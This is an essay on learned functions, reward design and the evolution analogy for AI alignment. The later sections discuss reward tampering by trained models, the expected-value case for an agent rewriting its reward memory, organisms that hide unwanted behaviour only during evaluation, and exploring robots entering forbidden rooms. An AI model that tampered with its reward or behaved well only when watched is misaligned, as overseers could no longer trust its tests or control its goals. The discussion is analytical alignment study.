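The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a problem about error that Jerry Fodor made famous. Suppose a thought is about whatever causes it. If Joan sees a small fox in poor light and thinks "cat", her thought must mean "cat or small fox", so she is not mistaken. Biological functions seem to solve the problem, because a thought could have the function of responding to cats even when a fox sets it off.

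Fodor argued that appealing to selection leaves content indeterminate. *Teleo-Inferentialism* (Hlobil, 2022) mentions one form of this worry, that theories which appeal to selection cannot explain how two thoughts can differ in content if the things they are about always occur together. Learning raises a similar difficulty. Suppose every red pellet a bird has eaten was also round and nutritious. The bird's history fits "peck at red things", "peck at round red things" and "get food" equally well. Offering it a red cube would show only what it is disposed to do, not whether pecking at the cube was a mistake.

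More training could narrow the possibilities. If red cubes taste bad, shape will have played a part in training the bird's later pecking. But some ambiguity will always remain, because no finite amount of training separates every pair of features. As with the hoverfly and the frog, this ambiguity makes it harder to say whether the bird is mistaken than whether it has failed, because the bird can have several purposes at once.

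### Does biology need malfunction?

In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Sheldon Davies challenges the idea that something can fail to fulfil its natural purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supports a *systemic* theory, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some activity of the whole system, and he and others argue that biology does not need a naturalistic notion of malfunction. A biologist could report what hearts usually do, what a particular patient's heart does and what will happen to the patient, without adding that the heart falls short of a standard.

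Applied to learning, this would mean that selection explains why rats form aversions, and an illness explains why one rat refuses corn, but neither explanation contains a standard that the rat could fail to meet. Defenders of selected effects answer that biologists distinguish proper functioning from malfunction, and that a theory based only on what parts contribute cannot explain the distinction. Some supporters of the systemic theory say that a malfunction is just statistically unusual functioning. This works better for hearts than for learned purposes, because if only one rat has learned to avoid soap, there are no other soap-avoiding rats to compare it with.

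Davies and his opponents may disagree less than they seem to, because his opponents also deny that a thing's function determines what ought to happen. They still disagree about whether "this heart is supposed to pump" states a fact that a description of causes would leave out.

### Does the rat have to see its response as right?

Hannah Ginsborg holds that following a rule requires taking one's response to be appropriate. The woman in Kripke's puzzle, asked to add 68 and 57, answers 125 and also takes that to be the right thing to say. Neither natural selection nor reward seems to guarantee this attitude. A rat could inherit a rule for learning, fall ill after eating corn, and refuse corn for the rest of its life without regarding the refusal as appropriate.

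Millikan could reply that taking an answer to be appropriate cannot set the standard, because people can do so when the answer is wrong, just as they can correct themselves wrongly. This reply is strong if the question is what makes an answer right, but weaker if the question is what distinguishes following a rule from merely conforming to it. One could accept Ginsborg's requirement for people doing arithmetic and still hold that a rat can fail at a purpose it has learned.

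### The rat that wrongly avoids corn

Suppose a rat ate corn, fell ill from an unrelated infection, and now refuses corn even though it is starving and has nothing else to eat. None of these positions implies that the rat has a reason to refuse. The table therefore leaves out reasons and shows what each position implies about learned behaviour in general.

| Position | What sets the standard | Can the behaviour fail? | Can the animal be mistaken? |
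|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | An inherited rule applied to the animal's experience | Yes | Yes, if it misrepresents something |
| Dretske | What the animal's own learning recruited a state to indicate | Yes | Yes, if that state misrepresents something |
| Shea | Selection, feedback, survival or design | Yes | Yes, if a misrepresentation causes the failure |
| Garson | Selection, including retention within a lifetime | Yes | Functions alone do not settle this |
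| Organisational view | The needs of a system that maintains itself | Yes | Yes, if its goals and actions are badly coordinated |
| Dong and Piccinini | Regular contributions to the organism's goals | Yes | Functions alone do not settle this |
| Davies | Nothing that biology needs | Not in a sense that biology needs | Not on biological grounds |
| Ginsborg | For rule-following, more than a history of selection or reward | Her requirement concerns rule-following | Only if it can take its responses to be appropriate |

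Millikan discusses this rat herself and says it fulfils its derived purpose even as it starves. Readers have to infer what the other positions imply about the rat from their definitions.

Hlobil's account of human reasoning, which resembles Millikan's, helps to explain why the rat need not have done anything badly. He says that a learned ability should be judged against the ability the person would have acquired if their inborn capacity to learn had worked properly on the same experience. He also points out that someone can use an ability well and still not succeed, as when unforeseeable roadworks block their way home. The rat's capacity to learn worked as it should, but the illness was misleading. A rat that responded to the same illness by avoiding its nest would have learned badly.

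On Dretske's conditions, the rat seems to make no mistake either. The internal state that now makes it refuse food correlates with the taste of corn, and it is tasting corn. The rat would be wrong only if the state represented poison. But the corn was never poisonous, so a correlation with poison can't be why learning recruited the state.

Shea's theory gives a different result from Millikan's if the illness was a coincidence. He excludes functions that come from accidental effects with no systematic explanation, and he allows bad consequences to stabilise a behaviour only if they resulted from doing the opposite. Eating corn did not cause this rat's illness, so feedback alone does not give the rat the purpose of avoiding corn, though it would have if the corn had been poisonous. The evolved mechanism might still give the rat that purpose, as with the infant who learns a new face.

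Garson's account fits lever-pulling better than it fits this aversion. An animal learns to pull a lever by trying several things and keeping the one that works. The rat can form its aversion after a single illness, before it has ever refused corn, so there are no earlier refusals whose good effects could explain why it refuses now. Garson could still look for a function in the neural connections behind the aversion, if they outlasted others because of what they did.

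The rat's refusal to eat corn looks worst on the organisational view, because it threatens the survival on which all the rat's other activities depend. The refusal also tends to preserve itself, since a rat that never eats corn cannot discover that corn is safe. In this respect it resembles the lone habit that Barandiaran and Rama compare to a parasite. Dong and Piccinini would probably also deny that refusing corn has a function here, although learning aversions regularly helps rats survive.

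All these philosophers could agree about what the rat ate, why it fell ill and what it will do next, and still differ over whether the standard for judging a behaviour should come from why the behaviour exists or from what it does for the animal now. A biologist studying why rats form such aversions has good reason to look at their history, while a vet trying to keep this rat alive has good reason to ask how the aversion affects it now. Their answers conflict only if the aversion has a single purpose.

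Whether the rat is mistaken also depends on what it represents when it tastes corn, which philosophers cannot settle by argument. If it expects to become ill, it is wrong about the corn, but if Garcia was right that such rats just come to dislike the taste, it may have no belief about the corn that could be false.

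## Models of why learners end up with goals other than the one they were selected for

A rat can sense tastes, hunger and pain but not how many descendants it will leave, so natural selection could improve its behaviour only by changing how it responds to what it can sense. Researchers have simulated this with programs that select learners for survival or eating, while the learners themselves respond to something else. The simulations leave out almost everything about real animals, but they let researchers do what they cannot do with a rat, which is inspect both what selection favours and what the learner is working towards.

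### Creatures that inherit what to like

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their simulated world had plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls to bump into. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move, and the evaluation network turned the same information into a number rating how good the situation was.

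A creature inherited its evaluation network and the starting state of its action network, but only the action network changed during its life. Moves that raised the evaluation became more likely in similar circumstances, and moves that lowered it became less likely.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world, and their version shows how strongly inherited weights shape what a creature learns. A plant four squares away registers as 0.5 and one three squares away as 0.67, so stepping towards a plant raises the evaluation of a creature born with a positive weight for plants, and it learns to approach food. The same procedure teaches a creature born with a negative weight to walk away from food. Survival determines which weights the next generation inherits, but during its life a creature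 learns whatever raises its evaluation.

Ackley and Littman reported that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. But they gave no statistical tests, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note that the original paper also left out the learning rates and many other settings. In the rebuilt version, each design ran 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps per run.

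| Design | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed networks, with neither | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

Combining evolution and learning again worked best, but it beat learning alone by only about 6%, and creatures that evolved without learning did worse than creatures that wandered at random. Replacing the creatures' neural networks with short lists of if-then rules made a bigger difference. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's runs with these rules, creatures that learned but did not evolve lasted 1,149.1 steps, longer than the neural creatures that did both. Evolution may need more than 2,000 steps to help. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population far beyond their original time limit, which was not possible in the new runs.

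It is odd that the learning-only creatures outlived creatures that never learned. Selection had not tuned the learners' evaluations, so they were learning to seek more or less arbitrary things. Perhaps learning stopped them from repeating a useless move, such as walking into a wall, whatever they were seeking. If so, a population's survival time is a poor guide to whether its inherited goals are good.

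Good inherited behaviour could also hide bad inherited goals from selection, which can correct a goal only through the behaviour it leads to. Suppose a creature is born with an action network that makes it flee from carnivores and an evaluation network that wrongly scores being near a carnivore as good. It flees, survives and has offspring that inherit both networks. Each escape lowers the score, so learning slowly weakens its tendency to flee, but if the creature breeds before that tendency weakens much, selection doesn't remove the mistake. The bad goal might do visible harm only if later creatures lived longer or learned faster.

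### When the best reward is not fitness

In Ackley and Littman's world, a mismatch between what creatures seek and what helps them survive looks like a defect that more selection would repair. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that selection can favour a mismatch. In their model the specification is *fitness*, a score for a whole life that stands in for reproductive success, and the reward is part of what the learner inherits. They define the *optimal reward* for a learner A as

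r\* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h),

where h is the history of a life in which A learns from r in an environment drawn at random, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. To estimate it, a researcher picks a candidate reward, runs the learner for a lifetime in many environments, averages the fitness it achieves, and repeats this for other candidates. Rewarding fitness directly is always one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that. It often does better.

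In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating stops hunger for one step. A thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The one that produced the highest fitness gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalised a hungry agent by an extra 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst affects fitness only by preventing the agent from eating.

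Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they ate too little. The best reward therefore used a small penalty, which gave agents a weak goal of getting water for its own sake.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a more extreme case. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid of three corridors, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. It plans using a model of its world that it builds from experience, but the model treats the worm's location as if it depended only on what the bird can currently sense.

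The best reward they found for this bird was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after 10 steps earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times as much as the 0.147 for having eaten. Repeating it after one step earns nothing. The bird is mostly after novelty, and this sends it systematically up and down the corridors.

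| What the bird's reward depends on | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, with a little for eating | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about worms usually starved, in effect, because its faulty model predicted worms where it had found them before, so it stopped exploring. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would not have the same need for novelty. Singh and colleagues say that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for a learner with unlimited time, an unchanging world and an adequate picture of its surroundings. They cite a similar argument about people by Samuelson and Swinkels, who concluded that evolution would not have favored valuing things like eating and sex if we fully understood how the world works.

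The bird's fondness for novelty is only a proxy for the specified goal, food, but it is the best thing for this particular bird to want. It becomes a liability if the bird's circumstances change, for example if a predator enters one corridor. However, the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on and searched the candidate rewards almost exhaustively. Natural selection has no such procedure. The results therefore show that selection would favour such goals if they arose, but not how often they do.

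### How value passes to earlier steps

A learner can also come to value things that its reward leaves out entirely. Many reinforcement learning programs, including the agent with the food and water, keep an estimate Q(s,a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When the agent takes the action, receives reward R and arrives in a new situation s′, it changes the estimate by a fraction α of the error

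R + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a).

Here max Q(s′,a′) is the estimate for the best action available in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if things turned out better than the agent expected.

Suppose an agent moves right across three squares and then onto a coin worth 1, which ends the level. Let the learning rate α be 0.5 and the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let all the estimates start at 0. On the first run, only the last move brings a reward, so its error is 1 and its estimate rises to 0.5. On the second run, the move from the second square leads to the third, where the best action now has an estimate of 0.5. The error for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225, although the move itself brought no reward.

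| Estimated value of moving right | First square | Second square | Third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After very many runs | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The value of the coin has spread backwards, one square per run. Singh and colleagues compare this to *secondary reward* in animals, where something that predicts food becomes rewarding in its own right. An agent that chooses by these estimates will head for the third square because its value is high, although the estimates contain no record of the coin.

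If someone takes the coin away after the third run, the agent corrects its estimates slowly. On the next run, the value of the third square falls from 0.875 to 0.44, but that of the second square rises from 0.45 to 0.62, because the agent updates it before finding out that the coin has gone. The second square's value starts to fall only on the run after that. If engineers have stopped the agent's learning, it never makes these corrections and keeps moving right indefinitely.

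An inherited reward, unlike an acquired one, can sustain a behavior that brings no other benefit. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues gave an agent two boxes in which food would appear only during the second half of its life. The best reward function they found penalized a hungry agent slightly less for a half-open box than for anything else it could experience without food. The agent spent 10,000 steps running between the boxes and opening them without finding food, so it was ready as soon as food appeared. If opening boxes had been only a secondary reward, learned through its association with food, the agent would have had no reason to start, and any habit of opening them would have died out without food.

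They draw the same contrast in animals. A signal for food loses its appeal unless food follows it at least some of the time, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without being paired with food. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no other reward, and children start exploring too soon after birth to have learned that exploring brings rewards. Making a goal useless and watching whether it fades, which is the test for an instrumental goal, can therefore also help distinguish acquired goals from inherited ones. But inherited rewards may not be permanent. In simulations by Bailey (2024), populations whose members updated their rewards through experience gave up an initially rewarding behaviour when their survival required it.

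### Training that produces a planner

In the examples so far, the learner's way of choosing actions was fixed in advance, and only its reward or its estimates changed. Training might also produce a program that does its own searching. In Ramana, Steve and John's *Dialogue on What It Means For something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana points out that a process that selects things by some criterion may or may not produce optimisers. When it does, one can ask how an optimiser's own criterion relates to the one it was selected by.

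AI researchers call a trained program a *learned optimizer* or *mesa-optimizer* if, while it runs, it compares possible actions using an objective of its own. The *base objective* is the one its designers specified. A network that has simply stored the right move for every situation is not a mesa-optimizer, even if training has highly optimized it, because it looks moves up instead of comparing them.

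Training should favour a planner over stored moves when situations vary a lot. In the world with food and water in different corners, there are 12 ways to place them, 36 squares the agent can be on, and four combinations of hunger and thirst. A table of the correct move for every case would have 12 × 36 × 4 = 1,728 entries. A planner that knows where the food and water are needs only a map and a way of comparing routes, and it can handle layouts that the table does not cover. A training procedure that favours compact programs would therefore favour planning, provided the program has enough computing power to search while it runs. With only one layout, or very little time to choose each move, stored responses would be more efficient.

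These are reasons to expect planners under certain conditions, but do not show that any particular network has become one. The clearest examples are programs in which engineers built the search themselves, such as PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues describe. PlaNet learns three models from experience: one estimates the current state of the world, one predicts what each action will lead to, and one predicts the reward. To choose an action, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome and total reward of each, and refines its plans towards the better ones.

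PlaNet scores its plans by the reward it predicts, and the prediction can be wrong. If PlaNet trained on the coin agent's levels, where the coin was always next to the wall at the end, its model could predict reward for touching the wall, and training would have no error to correct. Even if one level in 100 separated the coin from the wall, a program that went for the wall would lose at most 1% of the available reward, so training would have little error to correct. The wall may also be easier to recognise than the coin.

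A learned planner may also value an intermediate step because it makes planning easier. Ngo and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned many human chess concepts, including king safety. King safety usually goes with winning but isn't the same thing, and a program that can look only a few moves ahead needs a measure like this to judge positions where nobody has won yet. The bird had the same problem, because it could not plan as far ahead as the next worm.

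A wrong objective makes the ability to plan dangerous in a way that stored moves are not. If PlaNet plans badly because it mispredicts the effects of its actions, better predictions will help. But Ngo and colleagues observe that if its model of reward is wrong, better predictions of those effects may make things worse, because PlaNet will pursue the wrong outcome more competently. Testing whether a program can get past obstacles would then show improvement even though the fault remained.

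### Does reward become the goal?

Training might leave a program with reward itself as its goal instead of the intended one, though researchers disagree about how likely this is. On one view, reward shapes a program's behaviour but need not become its goal. In the three-square level, reward changed some estimates and then played no further part, and a program that heads for the third square isn't trying to increase its reward. Training also strengthens only what the program has done. If the program has never altered the record of its own reward, training has never strengthened that behaviour, so the program has no particular tendency to try it.

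This argument assumes that a program's goals develop from the actions and situations that training rewarded, and that in new situations those goals still concern roughly the same things. The assumption fits simple programs well, but it is less reliable for a program that knows how training works and can think of actions it has never taken.

The opposing view starts from a capable agent that is trying to work out what its past rewards were for. All its experience fits two hypotheses: reward comes from reaching the coin, or reward comes from a high number appearing in a certain place in a computer's memory. Playing properly scores 1 under either hypothesis. If the agent could also write 100 into the memory, doing so would score 100 under the second hypothesis and nothing under the first. If the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability p, tampering has an expected score of 100p, which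 is better than playing properly whenever p is above 0.01. The agent could also test the second hypothesis by tampering once on a small scale. The recorded number would rise without the agent reaching the coin, which would be new evidence for that hypothesis.

The argument that an agent will interfere with the source of its reward assumes that the agent chooses plans by the reward it predicts, considers hypotheses about where reward comes from, and has a way to interfere without unacceptable drawbacks. The last two conditions become easier to meet as programs become more capable. Critics dispute the first. A planner that scores its plans by closeness to a wall could understand how to change its reward and have no reason to do so. The arithmetic behind the argument shows what an agent would do if predicted reward were already its goal, but not whether training gives it that goal.

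Which view is right therefore depends largely on what kind of program training produces. PlaNet fits the second view better, because its engineers built it to plan for predicted reward. But its model may have learned to predict reward from features of the world, in which case PlaNet would aim for those features. A network in which training has only strengthened successful tendencies fits the first view better, at least until it can reason about its own training.

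Animals will work for electrical stimulation of the brain, which is very close to the reward signal itself, and Singh and colleagues note that they do so enthusiastically even when they lack nothing else. This doesn't settle whether learners come to pursue reward itself, because both views predict it. When a rat presses a lever and receives stimulation, the pressing becomes stronger whether or not the rat has any general interest in reward. A learner that interfered with its reward before it had ever been rewarded for interfering would be better evidence.

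The models that progressed from small tricks to tampering with their reward code, described in Google DeepMind's 2025 document, come closer to such a case. Their tampering is some evidence for the second view, because it went further than the tricks they had learned first. It also fits the first view, if training had strengthened a broad tendency to take shortcuts. They tampered only occasionally, which is hard to reconcile with a settled aim of maximising reward unless they usually failed to see the opportunity or judged it too risky. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's 2026 simulation cannot help decide between the views, because nothing its creatures do can change their evaluation networks.

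Good behaviour during a test is weak evidence about which view is right, because an agent that wants reward may do the task just to get it. Something similar can happen without any planning. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop an unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. Selection had penalised the behaviour only during evaluation, so organisms that suppressed it only then did best.

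### Robots that set their own goals

Some engineers want learners to acquire goals that nobody specified. *Open-ended learning* robots have no assigned task while they explore. They choose their own goals, guided by built-in rewards for novelty, for surprise, or for getting better at something. Their designers hope the skills they pick up will be useful when a person later gives them a job. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, say that this tends to work in simple laboratory settings because there is so little to learn that the robot's skills are likely to match what a user asks for. The bird in the corridors was also in a simple setting, and its appetite for novelty led it to worms because there was almost nothing else to find.

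A household robot driven to explore could spend its time on things of no use to anyone. Baldassarre and colleagues give the examples of a robot searching someone's bag, breaking fragile objects while handling them, or entering a forbidden room. They propose limiting the robot's exploration with a *purpose*, which is what the designer or user wants from it, such as having fruit sorted into separate containers. The robot carries an internal version of the purpose, called a *desire*. A desire that the designer builds in is a *need*, such as keeping the battery charged, and one that the robot learns from a user is a *mission*. The robot then works out specific goals that would satisfy the desire in its current surroundings, so sorting fruit might mean putting bananas in a basket in one kitchen and apples in a pot in another.

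A desire matches its purpose if both pick out the same state of affairs in every setting. Baldassarre and colleagues call achieving this match the "purpose-desire alignment problem" and present it as a challenge for robotics. It is hard for the same reason as with the coin. A robot that learned its mission in a kitchen where the bananas always went into a yellow basket might have learned to sort fruit or to match colours, and its user would find out which only when it reached a kitchen with a yellow bin. Building the desire in avoids the risk that the robot learns it wrongly, but this works only for purposes the designer can foresee and state. Even a robot that learns its mission needs a built-in criterion for deciding what its user wants, and that criterion can itself be a proxy, such as whether the user smiles.

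## Human aims and reproductive success as evidence

Humans are the most common example people give when arguing that a learner's aims can depart from the criterion that shaped it. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet people want sweet food, sex, status and children for their own sake, and many use contraception. Biologists call the criterion *inclusive fitness*, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives reproduce. According to the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so it could hardly have been anyone's conscious goal.

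Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation, such as a liking for sugar, is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. Selection affects which mechanisms people inherit, but it cannot adjust them to one person's situation. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. If people's tastes changed to maximize their fitness, someone who ate too many calories and too few vitamins might begin to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers. Rats short of thiamine do come to prefer a flavour that thiamine has followed, but this preference comes from another specific mechanism, not a general concern for fitness.

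### Do people want to spread their genes?

Sperm banks offer a simple test of whether men want to spread their genes or just want children. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would pay to donate sperm. In practice, the banks pay the donors, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

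Jacob Cannell mentions exceptions in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. He cites men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and some who commit serious crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that a few people may be maximising their genes, but thinks they are very rare.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) relies more on thought experiments. He asks whether readers would agree to die if something built from their atoms then spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Most would surely refuse, but answers to imaginary offers are weaker evidence than how men respond to sperm banks, which offer a real chance to spread their genes and require little of them.

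### Do small families pay off later?

People might still act in ways that increase their fitness without aiming to. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, the number of children per mother in most European countries began to fall in the later nineteenth century, typically from more than five to fewer than three, even as living standards rose. Parents with fewer children can spend more on each. If those children do better as a result, a small family might eventually produce more descendants than a large one.

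Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They estimated the size of the family each person grew up in and used official registers to trace all descendants born by the end of 2009. They then compared the school performance and income of these people and their descendants, and how many survived to 16, married before 40 and had children.

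Small families did bring social success. People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, enough to lift an average pupil above about 63% of the others. They also had higher incomes. Most of these advantages lasted into later generations but shrank. Family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the children and 0.3% among the great-grandchildren.

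The advantages did not produce more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren of small families were no more likely to survive or marry, and they did not have more children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness. They multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect by the share of that descendant's genes inherited from the cohort member, then added up the results. Suppose a woman has two children who are too old to have more children and three grandchildren who can each expect one more child. Her children add nothing, and each grandchild adds 0.25 × 1, so her score is 0.75.

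This score rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, even among the largest families. If moderate families had the highest fitness in the long run, it should have peaked at a moderate number. The correlation between number of children and estimated fitness was 0.84, yet the average cohort member had only 1.7 children.

This is good evidence against a hidden reproductive benefit in twentieth-century Sweden, but nobody assigned people to large or small families. Those who had many children may have been healthier, or keener on family life, and passed these traits on, so the results don't prove that a couple with two children would have gained by having a third. The study also covers one region of one country with a strong welfare state. Inherited wealth might matter more to a family's survival in a famine or a war, which these families largely escaped.

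Limiting births may have made more reproductive sense in the past. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports evidence from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced.

### Why fertility fell

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's explanation fits the Swedish results well. As Goodman and colleagues describe it, people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to weigh family size against them, because these advantages used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. In modern economies, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education and prospects, but nearly every child survives regardless. The same evolved tendency now leads parents to have fewer descendants for the sake of wealth and status that no longer increase the number.

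A simpler explanation is the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* presents alongside Kaplan's. According to this hypothesis, people evolved to want sex, and contraception separated sex from reproduction. This explains how people can have few children without giving up sex, but fertility in Europe began to fall long before the contraceptive pill.

Researchers who consider low fertility adaptive argue that it could lead to more descendants in the long run if wealth passes reliably down the generations. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that much of the early support for this argument came from theoretical models. Goodman and colleagues' data contradict the argument's main prediction, but *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a 2025 review, still presents both adaptive and non-adaptive readings of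 low fertility.

Even a complete answer would not show what people are trying to do. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) argued that studies of whether behaviour is currently adaptive do not test hypotheses about how the human mind is designed. Even if small families had produced more great-grandchildren, parents might have wanted only their children to do well. The Swedish data show that a proxy no longer leads to what selection favoured, but the evidence that it is a proxy comes from choices such as those at the sperm bank.

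### The argument about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares use the human case to argue that developers cannot tell what an AI system will want from what they trained it to do. The argument has four steps:

1. Selection judged mechanisms only by their results, so any desire that led ancestors to spread their genes would have served.
2. The desires that people inherited led to reproduction under ancestral conditions, but fitness itself was not among them.
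3. Technology gave people ways to satisfy those desires without reproducing.
4. Training also favours whatever produces good results, so a trained system may have desires that match its developers' wishes only until it gains new options.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses food as an example. A liking for sugar and fat helped people eat well when both were scarce, but then people invented fast food. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) also includes sucralose in its paraphrase of the book. An observer of early humans would have had trouble predicting that their descendants would enjoy a sweetener with almost no food value.

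One objection is that many people do want children, so selection partly succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a thought experiment in which a treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery, making the child immune to disease without changing its personality. They expect most parents would welcome the treatment, which suggests that parents care about the child and not its genes. An AI might similarly care about something close to human welfare and, once it had the means, pursue a version that people would find worthless.

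Soares thinks it should be uncontroversial that people do not maximise fitness. He considers it more debatable, though still true, that the future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness.

### Does training work like natural selection?

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the fourth step. Most AI systems learn by *gradient descent*, a procedure that measures the error in a network's output and slightly changes the numbers inside the network to reduce that error. It therefore acts directly on the network that will later make decisions. Selection acts only on genomes, which specify how a brain starts out and what it finds rewarding, and the brain then learns for itself.

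Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them, while selection takes a single step. Selection never corrects a person who is learning the wrong thing, and the brain's reward system does not measure fitness. Pope argues that a developer could reproduce this arrangement only by building a learner whose objective left out human values, giving it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process received, and leaving it unsupervised.

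Pope also denies that modern people are like a trained system in a new setting. The coin agent was trained on one set of levels and then tested on different ones, but modern people did not grow up in an ancestral environment before encountering ice cream. They learned to like it by eating it, so Pope treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data. He considers learning within a lifetime a better comparison for AI, though he says this is a low bar.

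Pope is right that selection had very crude control over what people learn. But direct control doesn't guarantee the intended goal. Gradient descent adjusted the coin agent's network throughout training, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Pope's point about separate training runs applies better to a taste for a particular ice cream than to the inborn liking for sugar, which evolved in one environment and now operates in another.

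Learning within a lifetime is not clearly more reassuring either. Many people refuse to try heroin although they expect it to be intensely pleasurable, so their goals are not just to get whatever their brains reward. The children who came to dislike an ice cream after chemotherapy acquired a useless aversion through a sound learning mechanism. But most children who grow up among people who care for them come to care about other people, which is closer to what AI developers want.

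Developers now train language models to reason at length before answering, so a model does more work between adjustments than it did when Pope wrote. This narrows one difference between training and evolution, but the same network still carries over from problem to problem, whereas every human brain starts again.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. It argues that this standard would rule out nearly every comparison with a past case whose mechanism people understood and did not find in AI. This is a fair objection to the breadth of Pope's conclusion, but it doesn't refute his account of the mechanism or the reason that account gives for expecting trained systems to stray less far than people did.

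### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala disputes the first step instead. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines a moth breeder selecting for a light colour, whose choices give the gene for lightness a fitness of 45 and the gene for darkness a fitness of 32.5. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours light moths, but the breeder is selecting for lightness, not fitness. In nature, the favoured trait also changes. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones did better again when the air cleared.

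On this view, selection gave people many desires, including for sex, for children and for the children's survival, and people still have them. Limiting families is not new. Sotala quotes anthropologists' reports that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. The desire for sex alone was therefore never enough to produce surviving children. He also cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children. He cautiously concludes that a system trained consistently to care about one thing might keep caring about it.

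A commenter replied that moths became darker because dark moths survived and reproduced better, so survival and reproduction are closer to the target than any colour. Sotala then accepted a weaker argument that a behaviour can persist after it stops having the effect that explains it, so an AI system may stop pursuing the intended goal when its circumstances change. He still rejected the stronger claim that we should expect its behaviour to become unrecognisable. The commenter thought the weaker argument was enough.

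Sotala's hopeful conclusion also assumes that developers can select for caring itself. A training procedure can reward only what it detects, such as answers that people rate as caring, and more than one motive could produce those answers.

### Does a large population count as success?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that critics have been looking at the wrong result, because although individual people may ignore their fitness, their imperfect desires have spread human genes enormously. He estimates that humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He also argues that if intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, there should be ruins left by clever species that died out. He accepts that human survival alone is weaker evidence, since nobody would be here to discuss the matter if humans had died out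 that way, but he counts the absence of such ruins as evidence in his favour.

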